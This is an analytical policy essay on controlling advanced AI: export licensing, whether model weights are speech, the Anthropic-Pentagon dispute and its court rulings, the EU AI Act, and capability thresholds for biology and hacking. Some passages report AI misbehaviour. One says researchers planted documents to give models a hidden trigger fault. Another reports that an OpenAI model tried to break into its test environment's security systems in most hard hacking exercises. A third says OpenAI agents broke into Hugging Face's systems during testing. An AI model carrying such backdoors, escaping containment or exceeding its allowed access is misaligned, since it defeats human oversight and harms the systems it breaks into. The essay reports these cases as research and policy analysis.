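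If a bank in Jakarta wants to use a restricted Chinese model, the developer needs a licence to install a copy on the bank's servers, but not to let the bank's staff send questions to its own servers in Shanghai. Under Lutnick's letter, both arrangements would have needed a licence if the model had been Fable 5.

| | Use through a website or programming interface | Installing a copy abroad | Weights already public |
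|---|---|---|---|
| US letter, June 2026 | Licence for every foreign person | Licence | Not applicable, as both models were closed |
| Chinese draft, October 2026 | Not covered | Licence for restricted models | Exempt |

The Chinese approach is much easier to enforce. A developer knows where it has installed its models, so nobody has to check the nationality of millions of users. The approach also leaves Chinese companies free to sell online services. The ministry says most AI technology will remain freely exportable.

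The ministry lists preventing misuse among its aims, but the draft seems less suited to that, because a hacker can use a model's answers without having a copy of the model. The draft would do more to protect Chinese know-how, since a foreign engineer can study an installed copy far more closely than a model offered through a website. The operator of a hosted model can still supervise its use, and Beijing can order the operator to block a user. American officials were more worried about the answers, which explains why they tried to control access even though they had less legal support for doing so.

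The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or research papers. It also offers simplified licensing for open-source exports, which suggests that a developer might need approval before releasing a new restricted model. For now, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk, October 2026).

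### What publication does to a control

The exemption that removed published encryption code from export controls also applies to AI. Once anyone may download a model's weights, BIS cannot control the model under any category it could write, however capable the model is.

Oddly, export law is strictest for models over which the developer still has some control, and it does not apply to open-weight models, which nobody controls. Anthropic can monitor how people use a hosted model, block an account or repair a safeguard overnight. The developer of an open-weight model can do none of this after release, and a user with modest skill can train the safeguards away.

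A foreign customer who loses access to a hosted American model can also turn to an open-weight one, possibly from China. William Reinsch, who ran American export controls in the 1990s, warns in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that strict controls push buyers towards other suppliers, as happened with encryption and satellites. He thinks loose controls are dangerous too, and doubts that any technical safeguard will work permanently. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue that export controls cannot stop leading AI models from spreading, so the United States should concentrate on regulating AI at home.

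Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic might have used the exemption for published software, because so many people already had access to Fable 5. Letting people use a model is an export only if using it means receiving it. But if it does, Anthropic had already released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, and the exemption would apply. Commerce could answer that software counts as published only if it is available without restrictions on passing it on, and Anthropic's terms have long restricted who may use its models and for what. The argument would not help with Mythos 5, which was never open to everyone.

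To keep dangerous AI model weights from foreigners, the United States would have to require a licence to publish them. The encryption cases did not settle whether the First Amendment allows such a requirement for model weights.

### Whether weights are speech

One argument for protecting weights under the First Amendment is that researchers publish them so that others can test a model, study how it works and build on it, much as they publish data or source code. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), a case about pharmacies' prescription records, the US Supreme Court said that creating and sharing information is speech. Weights are information in the ordinary sense. Few people can read them, but few can follow a page of source code either, and the First Amendment does not protect only writing that is easy to read.

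However, the appeals courts in the encryption cases protected source code largely because programmers use it to explain ideas to one another. A training program sets a model's weights, and people learn little by reading them. Specialists can extract some meaning from weights with software tools, but people can also learn from objects that express nothing, such as rocks. Zimmermann's supporters could print his encryption program as a book, but a printed copy of DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion weights would run to 671 million pages at 1,000 weights per page, and its only practical use would be to scan it back into a computer.

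A court could also accept that weights are speech and still let the government restrict their publication because of what they do. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court in New York treated a program for unlocking DVDs as speech but upheld an order that stopped a website from posting it, because the order was aimed at the program's function and not at any idea it expressed. The government could make a similar argument for a rule against publishing weights that help people break into computers. This middle position seems most likely, since judges would be reluctant either to leave weights wholly unprotected or to put the most capable models beyond regulation.

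Hosted models raise a different claim, because the speech at issue is the answer a user receives. Legion argued that Fable 5 and its answers are "informational materials", a category Congress has protected from economic sanctions since 1988. But Lutnick did not use sanctions law, and the export control act has no such exception. Sanctions already cover some cloud services for Russia, and they would otherwise fit access to a model better than export law does, but officials who used them would face the exception for informational materials.

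Even if weights receive only limited protection, a licence to publish them would need clear criteria, a deadline for the decision and a prompt way to challenge a refusal in court. The lack of such safeguards was one reason the appeals court ruled for Bernstein in the opinion it later withdrew. Lutnick's first letter gave Anthropic no test its models had to pass. If officials sent a similar letter to a developer about to publish its weights, a court challenge would closely resemble Bernstein's.

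## Military use of commercial AI models

Before the export order of June 2026 sorted Anthropic's users by nationality, some AI developers had sorted theirs by occupation and refused to serve armies. A company can easily apply such a rule in advance, because it usually knows whether a paying customer is a defence ministry, and can easily enforce it by closing the account. But armies use language models largely as other big employers do, to summarise reports, translate documents and write software, so the rule also blocks much harmless work. Between January 2024 and February 2025, OpenAI, Meta and Google each dropped or narrowed their limits on military use.

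### How the bans ended

OpenAI's usage policy explicitly banned "military and warfare" uses until 10 January 2024, when the company deleted those words. Sam Biddle reported the change in The Intercept two days later. OpenAI kept a ban on using its service to develop or use weapons. It explained that some national security work was beneficial and that it was already helping DARPA with tools to secure open-source software. In December 2024 it agreed to work with Anduril, a weapons maker, on defences against drones. A system that shoots down drones is a weapon in the ordinary sense, so even the narrower ban needed interpretation.

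Meta's licence for Llama, its family of open-weight models, bans military use in general terms, but Meta makes exceptions based on nationality, much as an export licence would. On 4 November 2024 it made an exception for American defence and security agencies and for contractors such as Lockheed Martin and Palantir. It made similar exceptions for Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and in September 2025 for NATO, the EU's institutions and several more allies.

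Google wrote its 2018 AI principles after employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage. The principles ruled out weapons and some surveillance but expressly allowed military work in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. On 4 February 2025, Google removed the list of things it would not build. Senior Google executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together on national security.

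| Developer | Earlier rule | Changed | What the policy permits now |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No military use | January 2024 | National security work that OpenAI approves; the general policy still bans developing or using weapons |
| Meta | No military use of Llama | November 2024 | Use by the armed forces of the United States and listed allies, and by American defence contractors |
| Google | No weapons, and no surveillance that violates international norms | February 2025 | No named military use is ruled out; Google promises human oversight and respect for international law |

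### Llama in a Chinese military laboratory

Meta's licence had already failed to keep Chinese military researchers from using Llama. On 1 November 2024, three days before Meta's announcement, James Pomfret and Jessie Pang of Reuters described a paper by six Chinese researchers, some of them from the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's main research body. The researchers had further trained an early 13-billion-parameter version of Llama on about 100,000 records of military dialogue to create ChatBIT, a model meant for gathering intelligence and supporting operational decisions. They wrote that ChatBIT beat some models that were roughly 90% as capable as GPT-4, but did not explain how they had measured performance or say whether the army used ChatBIT.

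Meta replied, correctly, that the use was unauthorised, but licence terms on published weights restrict only people who intend to obey them. Until that week, American contractors who followed the licence could not use Llama for defence work, while researchers at a Chinese military academy could still download it.

Meta also said that one outdated American model was irrelevant when China was investing so heavily in its own. That is a fair point about the harm, since a research paper about a small model is far from a working military system. But it doesn't show that the licence can prevent military use, because a much stronger model would have been just as easy to download.

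### The two uses Anthropic would not allow

A company that keeps its model weights private can at least choose its customers, and Anthropic chose the American military early. Defence and intelligence agencies have used its model Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, also had dedicated versions called Claude Gov. In July 2025 the department agreed to pay Anthropic up to $200 million over two years. The fullest account of what followed is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts.

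Military users of Claude had looser terms than the public. They could use it for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but their terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

In autumn 2025, during talks with Anthropic about GenAI.mil, a platform that offers AI models to Pentagon staff, the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two restrictions. On 9 January 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth extended the demand to every contract for AI services in a memorandum requiring "any lawful use" wording.

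Anthropic's chief executive gave a different reason for each of the two limits. On surveillance, Amodei (2026) argued in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the law has not caught up with AI. American agencies can buy detailed records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but a model can assemble millions of them into a picture of anyone's life. A promise to stay within the law would not prevent this, because the practice may already be legal.

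He accepted that autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human, "may prove critical for our national defense", but he objected to them because he thought today's models would make too many mistakes. He offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable, but wrote that it had not accepted. He could therefore have dropped this limit once the technology became reliable enough, whereas better technology would only make the surveillance problem worse.

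The Pentagon argued mainly that elected leaders and the officers under them decide how the country fights, within laws that Congress makes, and that a supplier should not add a second set of rules. The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. If that was true, the two sides wanted much the same thing in practice but disagreed about who should have final authority.

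Officials also worried that commanders would have to depend on Anthropic for exceptions to either limit. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get one. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's part in a military operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports that Anthropic gave the court identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Amodei had assured the Pentagon that the company did not object to Claude's use in that operation.

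The developer was not refusing military customers, since it had no objection to helping in a raid on a foreign capital. Both sides accepted the army as a user, so identifying the customer could not settle the dispute. They disagreed about two uses, neither of which appears on any control list.

Neither side's wording would have been easy to enforce. Limiting the Pentagon to "lawful" use is a loose restriction because it writes some of the rules itself. Its directive on autonomous weapons, which it can revise alone, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but does not ban fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic's terms were more specific, but the company could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of stopping a forbidden use. It relied on the Pentagon's promise, as an exporter relies on a buyer's signed assurance.

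### From a contract dispute to a security risk

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, meaning a supplier whose products could compromise military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei pointed out that Hegseth was threatening both to treat Anthropic as a danger to national security and to treat Claude as essential to it. Amodei publicly refused the demand on 26 February.

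The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation on social media and barred military contractors from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this barred a company that sold boots to the army from using Claude for its accounts. The formal letter, which arrived on 4 March, was narrower. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) told customers that it affected only their use of Claude as a direct part of contracts with the department.

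OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. OpenAI said it accepted use for all lawful purposes, with terms holding autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance to existing law and policy, and kept its own safety software running. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei called this software "safety theater". His criticism is strongest on surveillance, where a promise to obey the law adds little if the problem is what the law allows. But a developer that runs the model on its own servers can block a request, which Anthropic could not do once Claude was on a military network.

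The Pentagon's behaviour at the time was hard to reconcile with fear of sabotage. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael told Amodei in an email about the latest draft contract that "we are very close here".

### Why two courts reached different results

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. One law, section 3252, lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier because an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a sensitive computer system. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, refers to "any person" and also covers someone who may "manipulate" a product. Only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, can review decisions under the 2018 law.

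In California, Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim on 27 August. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. Neither side disputed that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model after delivering it. The government's remaining argument was that it could not trust a company that criticised it in the press. Lin held that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech, denied it a hearing beforehand, and applied section 3252 to a company that did not meet the definition. She noted that agencies were meanwhile working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model, and stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

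In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) objected that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty an army faces when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses. Even Lawfare, a legal website that questioned Hegseth's methods, accepted that Claude posed "some concerning vendor reliability issues" from the government's perspective.

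The D.C. Circuit gave that concern much more weight. In April it refused to suspend the designation, describing the harm as a "relatively contained risk" to one company's finances during an active war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the exclusion 2–1. The majority held that the 2018 law does not require a bad motive, because its definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

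Anthropic had answered that it has no remote switch. The appeals court majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour in training each new version, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using models "trapped in amber". Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's fear of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. On free speech, the majority found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's opinions.

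Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Because the law lists manipulation alongside sabotage and malicious tampering, she read "manipulation" as covering deliberate deception. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports her view that the term does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

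The majority is right that an army needs new versions of a model and cannot foresee everything they will do. That justifies preferring a supplier that sets no conditions, which nobody disputed the Pentagon could do, but it is a weaker reason to call a supplier a security threat. Every developer shapes its models through training, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before using it. The designation also discourages other developers from limiting military use, since a company that keeps even one limit now risks being treated as a danger to the country as well as losing the contract.

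Both decisions remain in force because they concern different laws. The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of section 3252. Lin's order set aside the designation under that section, but Claude remains excluded from the Pentagon's systems under the 2018 law. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, Vincent (2026) reported in September that the Pentagon had nearly finished replacing Claude.

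On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear it, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

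### One model for a hospital and an army

The EU's AI Act separates civilian from military use by law instead of by contract. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", regardless of who operates them. A private contractor that runs a targeting system for an army is therefore exempt, just as the army would be. One reason for the exclusion is that the EU treaties leave national security to the member states. Like the EU's former civilian-only rule for research funding, the exclusion depends on an exclusive purpose, which a general-purpose model does not have.

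The EU AI Act's military exclusion covers AI systems, meaning finished applications, but the Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. A developer that sells the same general-purpose model to a hospital in Lyon and to the French army must therefore still document the model and, if its training compute exceeds the Act's threshold, meet the duties on systemic risk.

If a hospital uses an AI model to decide which emergency patients a doctor should see first, the EU AI Act classes the tool as high-risk and imposes duties on testing, record-keeping and human oversight. If army medics use an identical tool only for wounded soldiers, those duties do not apply because the purpose is exclusively military. They apply again if the army's hospital uses the tool in an emergency department open to civilians. If another unit connects the model to drone video and uses it to suggest targets, the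 Act does not apply to that system.

The Act therefore regulates AI for medical triage more strictly than AI for military targeting. Armies must still follow other law, chiefly the law of armed conflict, which requires them to distinguish civilians from combatants. But that law applies to states and soldiers, and it gives the developer no equivalent duty to test the model for targeting.

The two customers also need different behaviour from the model, so training that satisfies one will frustrate the other. The hospital wants the model to refuse to help anyone injure people, while the army may want to know how to destroy a bridge. Something similar happened inside the American government in 2025, when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. The U.S. District Court for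 the Northern District of California found that Anthropic worked with the agency and its suppliers to fix this.

Claude Gov was a more permanent answer to the same problem. A developer can give different customers different versions, so that a hospital's version keeps its safeguards while an army's refuses fewer requests. But the versions still share most of their training, so an army that adopts one also adopts any flaws in the original.

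### Whether armies should have separate models

Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker argue for a much cleaner separation between commercial and military AI in *Mind the Gap* (2024). Khlaaf and Myers West work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, and Whittaker runs the messaging service Signal. They criticize debates about dangerous AI for dwelling on its hypothetical use in chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, while armies already use AI for intelligence, surveillance and choosing targets, where errors kill civilians.

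They also argue that commercial models can help an army find and track people, because developers train them on text from across the web, which contains a great deal of information about identifiable people. Nobody can reliably remove this information from a finished model or stop the model from using it. A company that releases such a model may therefore be spreading a military capability without intending to. Limits on training compute would not prevent this, because a fairly small model can be useful for surveillance.

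They also argue that commercial models make military systems easier to attack. An enemy can practise attacks on the public version and then use what works against the military one. It can also plant text on websites that developers are likely to collect for training. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in 2023 that about $60 would have been enough to tamper with 0.01% of two large image collections used for training. In 2025 researchers from Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that 250 planted documents could give a model a hidden fault, and that larger models needed no more than smaller ones. The fault they tested only made models produce gibberish when a prompt contained a certain phrase, but this could be serious if an enemy triggered it in a command post.

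Khlaaf and her co-authors conclude that it may be necessary to insulate both military AI and personal data from commercial models. An army would then train its own models on data whose origin it knew.

The usual objection to separating military models from civilian ones is that armed forces would lose access to the best models. Leading models are good at military tasks largely because they are good at most tasks, and civilian customers pay for that. Anthropic's Pentagon contract was worth at most $100 million a year, less than 1% of the company's reported annualised revenue of about $14 billion at the time. A defence ministry that trained its own model would have to bear the whole cost, compete for the same engineers, and start again every few months to keep up. Its army might then have worse models than enemies that did not separate theirs. In his January memorandum, Hegseth took the opposite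 approach and asked for the newest models within 30 days of their public release.

The reply is convincing for office work, programming and cyber defence, where general ability matters most and people can check the results, but much less convincing for choosing targets. A small model trained on known images to recognise one kind of vehicle is easier to test than a chatbot, and text from websites cannot corrupt it because it was not trained on any. Amodei's own view that leading models are too unreliable for autonomous weapons supports separation for these systems.

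The Pentagon has so far preferred a compromise. Vincent describes early deployments of "military-tuned" versions of leading commercial models. These versions keep the general ability of the commercial models, but also the shared weaknesses that worry Khlaaf and her co-authors.

Full separation would let export officials use the category "specially designed for military use" again, because a model that an army trained on its own data for its own purposes would be a munition in the ordinary sense. But commercial models would remain as useful to armies as before. The researchers who built ChatBIT started from a civilian model, and a separate American military model would not have stopped them.

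## Sorting AI models by dangerous capability

A civilian model can end up in a military laboratory, and a fairly small training run can produce a powerful model, so a regulator may do better to test what models can do. Under a capability threshold, a developer whose model can do a certain dangerous thing has to add safeguards, inform a regulator or hold the model back, regardless of who the customers are or how much computing was used to train the model.

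### The "dual-use foundation model"

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 brought this idea into American policy by defining a "dual-use foundation model". According to the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), such a model is "trained on broad data", has "at least tens of billions of parameters" and is useful in many settings. It must also show "high levels of performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security", the national economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it does. The order's examples of such tasks were helping non-experts to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyber attacks, and evading human control by deception.

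The order kept the term "dual use" from export control but gave it a meaning closer to its meaning in research ethics. The definition doesn't mention armies. A model that excelled at planning supply convoys would not have met it, but one that could teach an amateur to make a nerve agent would have, even if no army wanted it. Since nearly every model has some harmful use, the words "serious risk" also narrowed the definition, much as "directly" narrows the definition of dual use research of concern (DURC).

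A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to block dangerous functions. This was sensible because users often find ways around safeguards, as the dispute over Fable 5 later showed. The size requirement was harder to defend. Many protein-design models are much smaller and are trained only on biological data, so they fell outside the definition no matter how dangerous they were.

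Officials had no agreed test for any of these abilities, so in the meantime the order used reporting thresholds of 10^26 operations for most models and 10^23 for those trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, before the Commerce Department had replaced these thresholds with anything better.

### What the current frameworks measure, and who decides

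Developers wrote many of the thresholds now in use. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. OpenAI's framework covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself, with two main levels, High and Critical. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) sets out the Critical level for hacking. A model reaches that level if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack given only a goal.

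OpenAI decides for itself whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. On 7 August 2026 it announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical level, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra was at the Critical level. It released the model two days later with stronger protections, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). Crossing the threshold did not stop the release, but it required OpenAI to satisfy itself that its safeguards were good enough.

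Anthropic's policy used to work in much the same way. Under the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy a model above a threshold only with stricter safeguards, called ASL-3. It rewrote the policy in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) explained that fixed thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models now passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either.

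The new policy separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. Its commitments became softer as the models approached the more demanding levels. Anthropic says no company could meet some of those levels alone, and cites a RAND report that calls protecting model weights against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". This is a fair reason to rewrite the policy, but the rewrite also shows that thresholds do little to constrain a company that can change them.

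The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives the thresholds some public authority. Developers sign it voluntarily to meet their duties under the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to models that pose systemic risk, which the Act mostly identifies by training compute. Signatories must consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyber attacks, loss of human control, and harmful manipulation. They set their own risk tiers, defined by what a model can do, and must include at least one tier that the model has not reached. If they find a risk unacceptable, they must reduce it before proceeding, or restrict or withdraw the model. They report their reasoning to the European Commission, which can ask questions and impose fines.

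The White House's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, creates a category called the "covered frontier model", which depends only on a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the NSA, rather than the developer, decides which models qualify, using a classified test. Developers may then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners. The order states that it authorises no mandatory licensing.

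| Framework | Dangers measured | Who decides | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework | Biological and chemical weapons, hacking, AI self-improvement | OpenAI | Safeguards before release, and at the Critical level during development too |
| Anthropic's policy | Chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research | Anthropic, with outside review in some cases | Safeguards and regular public risk reports |
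| EU code | Weapons, cyber attacks, loss of control, manipulation | The developer, supervised by the Commission | Reduce the risk, or restrict or withdraw the model |
| US order | Hacking | The director of the NSA | Voluntary government access for up to 30 days |

Ten days after the order disclaimed mandatory licensing, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mayer Brown reports that on 26 June another developer, at the government's request, released its new models first to a small group of partners. Companies may therefore see the voluntary process as the safer choice.

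The administration finished the framework in August but did not publish it. People briefed on the text said that a covered model had to be closed, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but that the text did not clearly define the last two criteria, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). One source told Axios in September that the definition amounted to telling companies "you know what I mean". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), but smaller companies could not learn which models the framework covered.

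One reason to keep the test secret is that a published test soon ends up in training data, and a high score may then show only that the model was trained on the answers. But developers can't plan for a secret threshold, and nobody outside the government can check whether officials treat companies alike. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and applies it. She proposes that federally funded research centres, which take no money from developers, do the assessments. This would keep the test classified while still providing a second opinion.

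### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

Most biology tests for AI models are written questions, and a model that answers them well may still be of little help in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI models help novices with laboratory work. Active Site, a research organisation, ran the trial in the summer of 2025 with 153 volunteers, mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience.

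Researchers randomly assigned 77 volunteers to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks, volunteers in both groups worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless type that doctors use in gene therapy. Staff taught the volunteers laboratory safety but no techniques, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

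Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three central tasks. The AI group had a higher success rate at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 procedural steps the researchers tracked. The researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

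The main result is only weak evidence that AI made no difference. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but far fewer people succeeded in both groups. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. One more success in the AI group would have made the two rates almost equal. The trial is better evidence against a very large effect, at least for beginners using the models of mid-2025.

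*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as beginners with only the internet. The beginners with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. The models often did better alone than with the beginners, so the beginners were not using them to their full ability.

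Laboratory work also requires skills that are hard to learn from text. Both groups in the Active Site trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. The models often gave wrong sequences and suggested the wrong materials, errors that a beginner could not easily notice. A threshold based on questions might therefore classify a model as dangerous when a threshold based on laboratory work would not.

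Neither study separates harmful ability from useful ability. A medical student may need to learn how to grow cells and produce a gene-therapy virus, and if the AI group had done much better, a university would have had good reason to buy the models for its students. The danger lies in what someone might make with the same skills, which the researchers deliberately did not test. That omission makes the trial ethical, but it also means the results can show only how much a model helps with laboratory work in general.

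### Astra's hacking tests

Hacking is easier to test than biology because a computer can check at once whether an attack works. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company's Astra model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of how well models can write attacks that use known software flaws. OpenAI suspected that some of the answers had been in Astra's training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. All 20 were in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages.

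On the new set, Astra ran its own code on the target much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's earlier model, and wrote far less text to do so. It also found and used two previously unreported flaws. Experts then tested Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system. In the browser, it built an attack that took control of the computer when someone opened a web file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user's account full control.

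This is much stronger evidence of ability than the biology trial, because Astra performed the dangerous task itself. The expert tests extend the evidence beyond the twenty flaws in one program, which alone would be weak support for a claim about "many" systems. The results come from the version of Astra that OpenAI gives to approved security specialists, so they show what the model can do but not what an ordinary customer can get from it.

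The tests still do not distinguish attackers from defenders. OpenAI is reporting the two new flaws to the software's maintainers, so a test of attacking ability will lead to repairs. A rule could treat a full attack differently from a list of flaws because it is closer to harm, but defenders write working attacks too, as security researchers pointed out in the dispute over intrusion software.

OpenAI also measured what its models tend to do, rather than what they can do. It gave them very hard hacking exercises and recorded whether they tried to break into the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. Without their usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. The tests distinguish good behaviour from bad only in the model itself. A model that behaves well may still write an attack for a user who has lied about owning the target.

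Testing can itself be dangerous. Before Astra's release, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. Astra was not involved. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks to improve its security. A threshold that applies only at a model's release would have come too late, which is a good reason to require safeguards during development too.

### Research of concern in AI

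Some researchers have tried to sort AI research instead of finished models, using the methods that biology developed after the mousepox experiment. One case persuaded many of them that this was necessary. In 2022 Fabio Urbina, who worked at a small American drug company, and three co-authors reported in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that they had redirected a drug-discovery model to generate toxic molecules. In less than six hours it proposed about 40,000 that met their criteria, including known nerve agents. The researchers did not make any of the molecules. The company's scientists had designed such models for years without thinking about misuse, until a Swiss laboratory invited them to speak at a conference on chemical and biological weapons.

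A model that helps chemists avoid toxic medicines has to include some information about toxicity, so its developers could not have left the harmful information out. But the research was narrow enough to fit the definition of DURC quite well. A reviewer could have seen before the work began that someone might directly misapply such a model.

Language models are harder to fit to such criteria. In 2023, Alexei Grinbaum and Laurynas Adomaitis proposed that developers and regulators adapt the DURC criteria to them. They thought the framework's use in biology had shown both its weaknesses and its advantages, and they also valued it as a way to raise public awareness of what generative AI could do.

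The word "directly" causes the difficulty. A method that makes language models reason better will improve their answers about vaccines, tax law and explosives, but only indirectly. A review committee that interprets the word narrowly will pass most of the research that makes models more dangerous, while one that interprets it broadly will have to examine nearly every paper on language models.

In 2023, Lucie-Aimée Kaffee and colleagues surveyed researchers in natural language processing, the field that studies how computers handle human language. Most respondents worried about misuse of their research but did little about it. The team defined dual use for the field as the intentional, harmful reuse of technology and research, and proposed a checklist that conferences could add to their existing ethics forms. The checklist would at least reach authors whose universities have no committee for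 such questions. But authors usually fill in conference forms after finishing the work, so it might change what they publish more than what they build.

Later work has returned to the models. In 2025 Jaspreet Pannu and colleagues proposed in *PLOS Computational Biology* that developers test biological models for "dual-use capabilities of concern", giving priority to those that could contribute to a pandemic. The proposal applies the idea of DURC to models, which can be tested, so reviewers would not have to predict the result of an experiment. It would also cover the small, specialised models that the 2023 order left out.

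Capability tests may themselves need this kind of review, since a study showing which models help beginners most would also help a terrorist choose one. Active Site's advisory board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security weighed the risks before approving publication. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a study from Los Alamos National Laboratory, argues for sharing such findings because they help people reduce risk and use AI for legitimate discovery.

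### What thresholds get wrong

Security specialists often object that a threshold for hacking ability hinders defenders, who need the same skill. The June 2026 order treats hacking ability as the sign that a model needs government review, but it also tells officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain such models where appropriate. OpenAI concedes that its new checks will sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work.

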